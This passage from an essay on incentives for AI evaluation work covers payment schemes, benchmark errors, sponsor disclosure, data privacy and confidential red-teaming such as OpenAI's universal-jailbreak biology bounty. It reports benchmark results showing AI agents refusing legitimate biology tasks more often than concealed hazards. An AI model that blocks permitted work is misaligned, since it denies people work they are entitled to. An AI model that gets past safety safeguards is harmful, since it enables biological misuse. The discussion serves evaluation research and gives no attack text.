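The simplest payment is a flat fee for every item the organiser accepts. Contributors know the fee in advance and take little risk, which suits people who can't afford to work for a chance of a prize. But an outstanding question earns no more than a barely acceptable one, so the fee rewards people for sending many easy items, and the organiser has to control quality when deciding which to accept.

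Prizes for the best items reward quality more than quantity, unlike a flat fee for each item. An organiser with $50,000 for 500 accepted questions could pay $100 for each, or give $5,000 to each of the best ten. A contributor who cares only about the average payoff will prefer the prizes if their accepted question has more than a 2% chance of winning one. Specialists with one exceptional question will usually prefer the prizes, while people with a dozen decent ones will usually prefer the fee. As with prizes for whole benchmarks, somebody has to decide which items are best.

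Offering authorship costs the organiser almost nothing and can be worth a lot to an academic, though it is worth much less to an engineer in industry. A hiring committee also learns little about what someone did from seeing their name in a list of a thousand.

An organiser can also reward contributors by letting them use the pooled data before anyone else. In the example of the ten laboratories, suppose half the value of the data comes from using it in the first six months, when only contributors have access. A laboratory that keeps its own data now gains $22,500, because it has to wait, while one that shares still gains $25,000, so sharing is the better choice even without a cash payment. This works only if early access is worth more than the $20,000 cost of taking part, and students and others who have nothing to contribute can't use the data during those six months.

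NIST's AITE programme also pays in information, which suits data providers who couldn't afford to run leading models on their datasets themselves.

### Paying for what an item adds

All these methods can overpay for duplicates. If two people send in nearly the same test cases, the second set adds little, but with a flat fee the organiser pays for both in full. The organiser could instead pay each contributor according to how much their data improves the whole dataset. But that improvement depends on what has already been submitted, so whoever submits first seems to have added the most.

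The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, solves this by averaging over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. If v(S) is the value of the data from a group S, and there are n contributors in all, contributor i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which the people in S, and no one else, arrive before i. The second is what i adds to S.

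Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe contribute test cases, and the value of a collection is the number of different failures it reveals in an AI system. Ana's cases and Ben's cases each reveal 60 failures, with 50 in common. Chloe's cases reveal 30 that neither of the others found. Together, the three sets reveal 100 different failures.

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
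| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **30** |

Under the Shapley value, Ana and Ben each receive $3,500 of the $10,000 and Chloe receives $3,000. A flat fee per failure reported would have given Ana and Ben $4,000 each and Chloe $2,000. Chloe receives more under the Shapley value because nobody else found the failures she found. In this example, the method splits the credit for each failure equally among the people who found it.

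In an open call, contributors can exploit this method by submitting the same cases under more than one name. If Ana submits hers under two names, the credit for the 50 common failures is split three ways, and she receives two of the shares. Her payment rises from $3,500 to $4,333, while Ben's falls to $2,667. An organiser has to check identities or remove exact copies before dividing the money.

The calculation also grows quickly. Twenty contributors can form over a million groups, which is too many if measuring each group's value means training or testing a model. Organisers can instead estimate the result from a random sample of the orders in which contributors could join. They still have to decide what "value" means, and contributors may dispute a formula that they can't check. The Shapley value also ignores contributors' costs. If Chloe's cases took $8,000 of work, she won't contribute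 again for $3,000.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI ran the largest public experiment in paying for test questions, offering specialists prizes and authorship for questions that the best AI models couldn't answer. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* promised $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, splitting the $500,000 pool equally between the two groups.

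Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and people with more accepted questions would appear higher in the author list. The organisers kept some questions private to detect models that had memorised the public ones. People who wrote private questions were eligible for both rewards, because otherwise contributors would have had a reason to hope that their questions weren't kept private.

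Questions had to be original, have a single answer that other experts would accept, and be hard to look up. The organisers advised contributors to have at least five years' experience in a technical job or be doctoral students or above, because undergraduates' questions had mostly been too easy for the models. They excluded questions about weapons and virology. Some researchers had sent in questions before this announcement, so they were apparently not attracted by the cash. The organisers made them eligible for the prizes too.

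*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers chose the questions. Contributors first tested each question on several leading models. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on the questions that passed, and organisers and trained experts made the final choice.

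| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts logged | over 70,000 |
| Questions that the models failed | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 |
| Questions in the public set | 2,500 |

The figure of 6,000 comes from the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in *Nature* in 2026, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed the public questions. Most were professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees.

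The prize money averaged about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. For anyone whose time is worth $50 an hour, that pays for about 45 minutes, and a question at the limit of a specialist's knowledge can easily take longer. About 4% of these questions won anything. One contributor's web page, itself titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports 14 accepted questions and a total prize of $500, or about $36 per question. The same page mentions with pleasure that co-authorship with the mathematician Richard Stanley brought its owner's Erdős number down to 3. (The number counts the steps of co-authorship between someone and the mathematician Paul Erdős.)

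The challenge attracted many qualified people. But everyone was offered both cash and authorship, so the results can't show how many would have taken part for only one of them. A small trial could have tested this by offering prizes in some fields and only authorship in others.

### How the filter selects faulty questions

The organisers paid for questions that models got wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the contributor's, so a question could also pass as hard because the contributor had made a mistake.

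A small proportion of wrong answers among the submitted questions can therefore become a large proportion among the questions that models fail. If each of the 70,000 attempts was a separate question and 5% had a wrong answer attached, there would be 3,500 faulty questions. A model is unlikely to give exactly the same wrong answer, so we can assume that the models would fail all of them. They would then make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that the models failed. The second column of the table shows the result if models improve enough to answer 95% of the sound questions.

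| | Actual pass rate | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions that pass | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Sound questions that pass | 9,500 | 3,325 |
| Faulty share of those that pass | 27% | 51% |

The filter gets worse as models improve, because it removes more of the sound questions and leaves the faulty ones. Some of the 70,000 attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question, so the percentages are only illustrative.

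Phan and colleagues explain that expert reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if this would take over five minutes, which may be why review didn't remove more of the faulty questions. Even five minutes on each of 13,000 questions adds up to more than 1,000 hours, and a question that deserves a $5,000 prize may take another specialist an afternoon to check.

The reward also affects how people revise their questions. If the models answer a question correctly, its contributor can make it harder or vaguer, and either change may get it accepted. A contributor could make a question vaguer without meaning to cheat, because once the models fail, the revision seems to have worked and nothing prompts the contributor to check the answer again.

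Several groups have since looked for errors. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) breaks down the results for 321 text-only questions: the literature contradicted about 30% of the answers, supported about 50%, and left about 20% open to interpretation.

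Phan and colleagues responded with their own review. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, they found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if they counted a question as disputed when even one expert dissented. They estimated 15.4% for the whole public set. They also note that some contributors based questions on their own experiments, which other experts can't easily check in the literature. This is a fair defence of some answers, but it leaves users with questions that hardly anyone except the contributor can verify.

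*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These numbers look much worse because the project checked each component of an item separately, so a corrected item didn't necessarily have a wrong final answer. Still, most of the questions needed more work after half a million dollars in prizes.

Errors in the official answers also distort the highest scores. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 85%. A model that scored much higher would have to be reproducing the errors.

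Afterwards, the organisers opened a bounty for reports of serious errors, hired students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and announced a version they would keep updating. Another approach would be to pay for checking before release. If a second specialist spent two hours solving each question at $100 an hour, checking all 2,500 would cost $500,000, the same as the prize pool. Checking only the 550 winning questions would cost $110,000.

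An organiser who can't afford this could hold back half of each prize until a second specialist, who hasn't seen the official answer, reaches the same one. This would reward contributors for catching mistakes before they submit. Contributors also need a chance to reply, because the second specialist may be wrong. In Phan and colleagues' review, a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that the others had missed.

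### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

The research organisation Epoch AI paid mathematicians as contractors to write problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics that it released in November 2024. For the hardest level, it also gathered about 30 mathematicians in Berkeley in May 2025. Lyndie Chiou reported in *Scientific American* that they would earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model couldn't solve, and that they found ten such problems.

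At that price, a mathematician can spend days on one problem. But payment still depended on a model failing to solve the problem, so the process could again favor faulty problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch's figure and those for Humanity's Last Exam come from different kinds of checks, so they don't show which benchmark had more errors, but they suggest that high fees and well-qualified authors can't replace independent checking.

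The other problem with FrontierMath was that OpenAI had paid for the work, which Epoch disclosed only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced an impressive FrontierMath result for its new o3 model. In January 2025, a contractor using the name Meemi wrote on the forum LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's role. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems from leaking, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems.

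Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch reported that Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, had heard from six mathematicians who made significant contributions. They told her they hadn't known that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors about OpenAI's funding. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and it hadn't said which company. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

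Epoch added later that month that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI, so that Epoch could test models independently.

A company can reasonably commission a test, but the problem here was that contributors agreed to a fee without knowing who the sponsor was. Suppose a problem takes $900 of a mathematician's time, the fee is $700, and the mathematician values helping to create an independent test at $400. Taking part leaves the mathematician $200 better off. If the work mainly helps one company and the mathematician places no value on that, taking part leaves them $200 worse off. An organiser who hides the sponsor therefore pays some contributors less than they would have asked for had they known.

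Before they begin, contributors need to know who is funding the work, who will own it, who will see the questions, who will see the answers, and whether anyone may use either to train a model. A promise not to train should be in writing, along with what happens if the company breaks it. Contributors should also know whether they can publish their own question later, and whether the organiser can change these terms without asking them. If a sponsor insists on staying anonymous, the organiser can at least say so and let people decide whether to contribute.

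Humanity's Last Exam was clearer about some of this. Its call for questions named both organisers and described the result as a public benchmark, so contributors could expect AI companies to read their questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* named Scale AI as the sponsor and required contributors to confirm that their work was original and that no employer had a claim to it. The terms covered contributors' obligations to the organisers at some length but did not specify who might use the questions or for what purpose.

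### Why laboratories lend structures to CASP

CASP, the protein-structure challenge, has been getting unpublished data from laboratories since 1994 without needing to buy it. Every two years, laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have just determined or expect to determine soon. Participants receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids, its building blocks, and predict its three-dimensional shape. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory's result.

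The laboratories give up little, because they normally have to deposit a structure in a public database to publish it anyway. CASP mainly asks them to keep it private until the predictions are in. Rivals see the sequence but not the experimental result. The request also comes at a predictable time, and Richard and colleagues note that people reserve time for a challenge they know will recur.

In return, the laboratories get expert analysis of their proteins and can describe them in joint papers. Some also get help with an unfinished structure. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (2021), by Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, reports that CASP gave laboratories predictions for seven proteins that they hadn't been able to solve in time. The predictions, made by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, helped the laboratories solve four of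 the structures and improved one that another laboratory had already solved.

The predictions were a better reward than most organisers could buy, because they helped the laboratories with work they were already doing. But the value of this reward depended on how accurate the predictions were. In CASP's early years they were much less accurate, so a laboratory that took part was mostly helping its field rather than itself.

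A safety organiser could copy the timing more easily than the reward. A team about to publish a new set of tests could first lend it to a prediction challenge such as AIMS's for a few weeks. The organiser would get items that no participant had seen, and the team would learn which of its results others could have predicted without running the tests. A team that meant to keep its tests secret would find this less attractive, since it would have to trust the organiser with them.

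### When the data is about people

People who contribute test questions choose what to submit, but data in social and medical research describes people who may never hear about the challenge. A reward that attracts participants can put the people described in the data at risk.

*Privacy, ethics, and data access* (Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) explains how the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge dealt with this. The challenge used data from a long-running study of nearly 5,000 American families, many of them disadvantaged. Entrants received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

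The organisers had removed names and other obvious identifiers, but someone could still identify a person whose record matched only one entry, on several details, in another database that contains names. The organisers tried such an attack on their own data and found that many of the people in it were unique in both sources. They then removed or altered the details most likely to help an attacker.

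They also considered who would want to attack the data, and listed privacy researchers, journalists, people who enjoy causing trouble, relatives curious about each other's answers, and participants who wanted to cheat. A participant who worked out who the families were could contact them, ask what had happened, and submit almost perfect predictions. Participants had won earlier challenges by identifying people in the data.

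A large cash prize would have made this kind of cheating more attractive, so the organisers instead gave the best participants a trip to Princeton University to discuss their work. If identifying the families cost $20,000 in time and data, nobody would do it to win a trip, but somebody might do it for $100,000. The website presented the project as a collaboration to help disadvantaged children, and the application form asked people why they wanted to take part.

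Besides relying on participants' good motives, the organisers banned them from linking the data to other sources and required them to submit their code with an explanation, so anyone who cheated would have had to disguise the method. They also kept publicity low by writing to population research centres and holding workshops at universities and conferences instead of seeking national press coverage.

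Of the 472 applications, about ten raised concerns. One applicant mentioned working on ways to link records in very large datasets, and another was interested in re-identification. The organisers spoke to both before giving them the data. A third, who had experience with re-identification attacks, didn't reply to a follow-up message and never received the data. Approved participants had to phone for the password, so someone who intercepted the email with the data link couldn't open the file. The call also let the organisers stress that the project was a collaboration between real people, rather than a contest to win by any means.

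All this took the organisers many hours and must have kept some capable people away. Google's bounty suggests that larger rewards can attract better researchers, and the Fragile Families organisers accepted the risk of missing some of them. That was reasonable, because a leak would have harmed the families, who had no share in any prize.

An organiser who needs a large prize can avoid part of the conflict by not releasing the data. Participants would submit programs, and the organiser would run them on its own computers and return only a score. Lundberg and colleagues mention this option as a simpler alternative to encrypting the data. It protects the families much better, but participants can't explore the records, and the organiser has to pay for the computing. For safety data drawn from real conversations with chatbots, where people may reveal illnesses or crimes, these drawbacks seem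 worth accepting before anyone advertises a $100,000 prize.

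## When results are withheld for security reasons

The families in the Princeton challenge needed protection from the participants. The organiser of a safety challenge may also have to protect people outside the challenge. A reliable way to get dangerous biological advice out of a chatbot would help both the chatbot's developer and someone planning an attack. Even a harmless test question is no longer useful for testing a model if the answer was in its training data.

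An organiser who withholds test questions only to protect the scoring can publish them once scoring is over, but one who fears misuse may never be able to. Researchers need to know which concern applies, because it determines whether they can publish later or not at all.

### What an organiser can keep secret

| What the organiser withholds | What secrecy can prevent | What the researcher loses |
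|---|---|---|
| Test items | Memorisation by models, misuse of dangerous questions | Citations and reuse of the items they wrote |
| A participant's own findings | Others copying an attack that still works | A paper, a talk, public proof of skill |
| Scores, or the names of the tested models | Attackers learning which model is easiest to misuse | A comparison that others would cite |
| The final report | Attackers learning how the safeguards work | A public record that the work happened and had an effect |

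An organiser can withhold one of these and publish the rest. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) did this with *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological work. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. In 46 of them, the request looks ordinary but the attached data conceal a hazard. The other 61 come from published research and only sound alarming. Anyone can see one example of each kind, but access to the full set is restricted.

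The paper still names its 16 authors, explains the grading and gives results for 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused legitimate work more often than concealed hazards. The authors can therefore take public credit for a striking result, even though hardly anybody can read the questions behind it.

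Readers can see only two of the 107 tasks, so they can't check how far the result depends on the choice of tasks. The specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, whereas the legitimate ones are full of terms such as "pathogen". A filter that reacts to words will therefore almost inevitably refuse more of the legitimate tasks. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that current filters respond to surface language. That seems right, but readers can't judge whether another team's selection would have shown the same gap.

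*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) withheld even less. The benchmark has three laboratory-related tasks, and the paper leaves out the prompt for only one, which concerns evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, still published the paper, and large AI companies use the benchmark to test their models. The biologists who provided human scores for comparison received $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours, so they earned at least $40 an hour. Their fee didn't depend on publication, so withholding the prompt didn't reduce it.

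Both benchmarks name the models and show which ones refused. This puts pressure on developers, but it also helps attackers choose which models to try first. NIST lets companies in its ARIA programme stay anonymous, which probably makes them more willing to lend a system. However, the testers then can't say whose system they tested, so customers can't avoid the weak ones. An organiser could compromise by giving developers a few months to respond before publishing the names.

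Developers often publish only part of a final report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's abilities and safety tests, summarises a longer internal report on safeguards and leaves out details that could help attackers. OpenAI also wrote four scenarios of new biological threats and showed them only to selected outsiders, whose review helped it develop six new tasks for testing its defences.

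A report may also be withheld for political reasons. In October 2024, researchers at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, tested several AI systems in an exercise connected with ARIA. *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*, a Wired article by Will Knight (2025), reported that the researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST had not published its report on the exercise. Knight's unnamed sources attributed this to fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* later discussed the exercise publicly, so at least its outline can't have been much of a security risk.

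Whatever the reason for withholding the government report, the participants lost the chance to cite it. An organiser can reduce this risk by stating in the rules when the results will be published, who may postpone publication and on what grounds. Anyone who postponed it for security reasons would then have to say so, which would make it harder to use "security" as a cover for embarrassment or a change of government.

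### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI keeps far more of its biology bounty secret. Participants look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on every one of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions. OpenAI opened the first round for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and repeated it for GPT-5 with the same rewards (OpenAI, 2025).

| Model | Applications opened | Questions | Top reward | Second reward |
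|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000 | none |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | not stated | $50,000 | none |

The second reward was for the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) no longer offered it, although OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success at its discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, both for GPT-5.6 and for the last weeks of testing on GPT-5.5.

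OpenAI invites biology testers it already trusts and selects others from applications that give their name, affiliation and experience. All participants sign a confidentiality agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, the agreement covered the prompts, the model's answers, all findings and all communications.

There are good reasons for most of these restrictions. A universal jailbreak is reusable by definition, and it may work on other companies' models too. Vetting lets OpenAI tell people testing its model from people trying to misuse it, which would be hard if anyone could claim to be taking part.

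In its announcements, OpenAI gives no figures on applicants, accepted testers or awards, and doesn't say whether anyone has won the top reward. We therefore can't tell whether it doubled the reward because too few people were applying, because nobody had succeeded, or because the models had become more capable, nor whether the increase worked. These figures would barely help an attacker, so security is a weak reason to withhold them.

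The programme OpenAI calls a bounty worked like a prize for a stated goal in the GPT-5.5 round, because only the first full success earned the $25,000. Suppose OpenAI accepted 20 testers and each had a one-in-five chance of a full success. On average, four would succeed, but only one would receive the reward. Each tester could expect about $1,240, compared with $5,000 if OpenAI paid everyone who succeeded. The other three would have done what OpenAI asked but could neither collect the reward nor publish. The July announcement doesn't limit the $50,000 to the first success, but it doesn't promise to pay later ones.

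The doctoral student and the salaried specialist from the participation condition show how confident a person must be in their own chances. We assume that a serious attempt costs each of them the same as before, and that confidentiality removes the paper, worth $4,000, from the student's non-cash rewards.

| | Chance of winning needed at $25,000 | At $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Student, allowed to publish | 2% | 1% |
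| Student, not allowed to publish | 18% | 9% |
| Specialist | 56% | 28% |

Doubling the reward gives both more reason to enter, but the student still needs a much higher chance of success than if OpenAI had kept the original $25,000 and allowed a paper. The specialist, who never counted on a paper, will enter only if success is fairly likely.

Confidentiality can also allow organisers to offer privileged access as a reward. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations test its safeguards for over a month. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see at once how the filters had labelled each attempt, neither of which a real attacker could do. Many researchers would value seeing how a leading company's defences work, and OpenAI could hardly offer that to the public. The GPT-5.5 bounty rules mention only the ordinary desktop version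 of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Since bounty participants have already passed a check and signed an agreement, OpenAI could cheaply make taking part more attractive by giving them some of the same access.

### What a ban on publishing does to entry

In the simple contest with a $100,000 prize and a fixed cost of $1,000 per entrant, a benefit worth $750 to each entrant raised the number of entrants from 10 to 20, as would raising the prize to $400,000. If that benefit is the chance to publish, a ban on publishing reduces the number to 10 again.

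Yet total effort falls only from $95,000 to $90,000, because the ten who remain each put in $9,000 instead of $4,750. The $400,000 prize would raise total effort to $380,000, so most of the extra money would pay for more hours from each person rather than more people.

How much a ban on publishing should concern the organiser depends on the task. Suppose 20 entrants would have an 88% chance of finding a particular fault. If only the total amount of work matters, the ban lowers that chance to about 86%. But if each person knows one approach, which has a 10% chance of revealing the fault however long they work on it, 20 people again have an 88% chance, while ten have only 65%. The ban therefore does the most damage in open-ended red teaming, where the organiser needs people who look in different places.

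The calculation assumes that entrants are all alike, care only about their average gain and can foresee how many others will enter. It also assumes that everyone benefits equally from publishing, win or lose, and that a twentieth paper about the contest is worth as much as the first.

The most doubtful of these assumptions is that losers benefit from publishing, and it greatly affects the estimate. If only the winner had anything to publish and that paper were worth $15,000, its value would add to the prize. Without a ban there would be √(115,000/1,000) = 10.7 entrants, so ten people would enter either way. A jailbreak contest is probably closer to this case, since people who fail to break a model seldom have much to write about. In a contest to build benchmarks, even a losing entry can become a good paper, so a ban would drive away more people.

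Real entrants also differ in how much a publication ban affects them. A professional tester who never planned to publish loses nothing, while a university researcher may lose the main reason for entering. The ten who remain are then likely to have similar jobs and use similar methods, so the loss of variety is greater than one would expect from the number of entrants.

Organisers can often restore part of what researchers lose under a publication ban. The next table includes the earlier case in which everyone can publish and shows what partial remedies achieve.

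| Value that each entrant keeps | Net fixed cost | Entrants | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | $250 | 20 | $95,000 |
| $600 | $400 | 15 | $93,333 |
| $375 | $625 | 12 | $91,667 |
| $150 | $850 | 10 | $90,000 |
| $0 | $1,000 | 10 | $90,000 |

In this model, restoring half the value brings back only two of the ten missing entrants, and restoring a fifth brings back none. A weak remedy is nearly useless by itself, but several can add up. For example, a delayed paper worth $375 to a researcher and a certificate worth $225 add up to $600, which is enough to attract 15 entrants.

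### Publishing without the dangerous details

The claim that secrecy must drive away good researchers depends on three assumptions: that confidentiality prevents them from publishing, that they take part in order to publish, and that nothing else can make up for not publishing.

The biology benchmarks are clear exceptions to the assumption about publishing. Their developers kept the dangerous material private and published the rest. This is harder for someone who finds a jailbreak, because a benchmark has a method and scores to describe in a paper, while a jailbreak may consist of little more than the text that has to be withheld.

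People can publish useful facts about an attack without explaining how it works. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it heard about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Customers and regulators can learn from this account that a determined expert can probably get past the safeguards, and it gives attackers very little help.

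The organiser of a private bounty could publish a joint paper reporting how many people took part, how long they worked, how many succeeded fully or partly, and which kinds of expertise helped. Participants who wanted credit could be co-authors, as the winners of the backdoor contest were. Publication attracts the most entrants when even those who find nothing get credit, so the organiser could offer co-authorship to everyone who makes a serious attempt.

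A joint paper doesn't show who did what. The person who found the only universal jailbreak is listed alongside someone who spent an afternoon on the challenge. The organiser also controls the text, and a company may be reluctant to report that testers got past its safeguards in a day. In a very small programme, a statement such as "one of our three virologists succeeded" may identify the person or reveal more about the method than it seems to.

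Naming people is often safe even when describing their work isn't. OpenAI's account of the tests names the UK institute but not the four private organisations that also took part. The organisations may have preferred not to be named. If not, OpenAI could have credited them publicly without revealing any prompts.

### Releasing the work later

In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose a contest in which secrecy ends at a fixed point. As in the International Mathematical Olympiad, participants would know the rules in advance but not the problems. They wouldn't even know what kinds of task to expect. Each team would hand over its model, or commit to one version of it, before anyone outside a small committee saw the questions. The organisers would then run every model with the same software and settings.

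They would first publish the rankings and a short analysis, then the questions, scoring code and software so that anyone could repeat the evaluation.

The proposal also addresses a weakness of permanently secret tests, which is that a developer can privately test many versions of a model and announce only the best score. Cruz and Aji cite a study that found one provider had tried up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing one. In the Olympiad, each team would get a single attempt.

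People who write the questions would receive credit too. A public list would name them as problem setters, and other researchers could cite the released questions. They might also win awards for the best task or the one that revealed the most about how models fail. In return, they would normally have to stay out of that round as competitors, so specialists who also build models would have to choose between the two roles.

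The organisers would encrypt the file containing the questions and publish its *hash* to show that nobody has changed the questions after seeing the entries. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Once the organisers release the file, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one. If the organisers find a scoring error during the contest, they would have to disclose it, correct it and rescore every entry.

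This arrangement suits questions that organisers keep secret only to prevent memorisation. Contributors wait a few months and then get nearly everything a public benchmark would have given them. The organisers have to find new questions for every round, because the released ones can end up in training data. Questions that would help someone make a weapon are never released, even after the round ends.

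Findings about a model's weaknesses need a different publication timetable from other results. Software security researchers often use *coordinated disclosure*, in which they report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline encourages the company to act quickly and lets the researcher plan for publication.

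It is harder to tell when a repair to an AI model is complete. OpenAI reports that one universal jailbreak succeeded in 10% of attempts during the company's own early tests of GPT-5.6, and in none after the company strengthened the safeguards. This shows that OpenAI stopped that attack, but not that it stopped every attack built on the same idea. The UK institute expects similar jailbreaks, which is a reason to be cautious about publishing even the blocked ones. If a model's weights are public, a repair doesn't reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

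A sensible default would be to publish the general type of weakness after a fixed period and withhold the exact prompts for longer. If the company wants a longer delay, someone outside it should decide. A doctoral student who has to finish within a year still loses out if the decision takes 18 months. If the delay halves the value of the paper, the model above predicts 12 entrants rather than 20.

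### Private credit and higher pay

Secrecy changes who enters a challenge at least as much as how many people enter. Many capable people don't need to publish. The bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed ranked money highest among the benefits of bug hunting and reputation second from last, so a confidentiality agreement may matter little to them. But a university researcher's next job may depend on papers that a hiring committee can read.

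Private certification might keep some of the academics. The organiser, or preferably an independent body, would confirm in writing that a named person had found a valid and serious failure, and perhaps how many other testers had missed it, without describing the method. This would help mostly with employers, who can ask the issuer about the work, and much less with an academic committee, which can't read or cite it. The certificate's value also depends on the issuer's reputation. One from an unknown organiser might be worth $150 to someone who has given up a paper worth $750 to them, which in the model is too little to bring anyone back.

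A participant could also record a finding by publishing its hash on the day they made it. They could prove to others that they had been first only if the organiser later lifted the secrecy. Someone could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash, so the participant should add a long random string to the text before hashing it. They would also need the organiser's permission, because a broad confidentiality agreement might forbid publishing even a hash.

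Higher pay is the simplest compensation, and a private programme can pay a flat fee to each tester it accepts. Paying $750 to each of 20 testers would cost $15,000 and, in the model, attract as many people as adding $300,000 to the prize. Flat fees work badly in an open contest, which would fill up with people who registered for the money and did nothing. The organiser of a private programme has already checked each applicant, and can choose people with a track record, limit the places and ask for a short log of what they tried. The logs would also show which approaches had failed, which the organiser would not learn by rewarding only successful jailbreaks.

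Google received more of the most valuable reports after it tripled its top reward, so it's reasonable to expect higher pay to attract some experts to secret work as well. But Wang and colleagues studied a change in pay, not confidentiality, so their results don't show how much money would make up for not publishing a paper. Someone with a secure salary may need little, but no realistic bounty may be enough for a researcher who will apply for a university post in three months.

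Paying a researcher to keep a result confidential also does not help the rest of the field. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a confidentiality agreement with one of them can stop the finder from warning the others. The organiser could allow private reports to other affected developers, which would reduce the harm without making the method public. The finder might also receive rewards from those developers.

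### Protection for testers outside the programme

A researcher whom OpenAI turns down, or who won't sign the agreement, can still try to test the model as an ordinary user. This is risky because a safety test looks much like an attack to the company. OpenAI warns that repeated attempts to get prohibited biological help can lead to restrictions, suspension or a ban. The automatic filters already block some requests from legitimate scientists. In tests by Wintermute and colleagues, the filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the tasks drawn from published research before the model had processed them.

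*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, or take other legal action against them, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing. These promises lower the entry cost in the participation condition. If a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of losing an account or fighting a legal claim, and either would cost them $20,000, the risk is equivalent to a $1,000 fee for taking part.

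Such a *safe harbour* most helps people whom vetting misses. An application that asks for affiliation and experience favours people who belong to an institution, and many of the best finders of software flaws began without one. With a safe harbour, they could run tests and show what they had found, without first having to persuade a company that they might find something.

A company's promise to protect researchers who test its model doesn't bind prosecutors, other companies or foreign courts. People with bad intentions can also claim to be researchers, so the company still has to decide who is acting in good faith, and for biology it may reasonably require researchers to identify themselves in advance. Permission to test a model also doesn't include permission to publish a dangerous result, so the promise makes researchers safer but doesn't help them get a paper or a payment.

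### Who checks the judges

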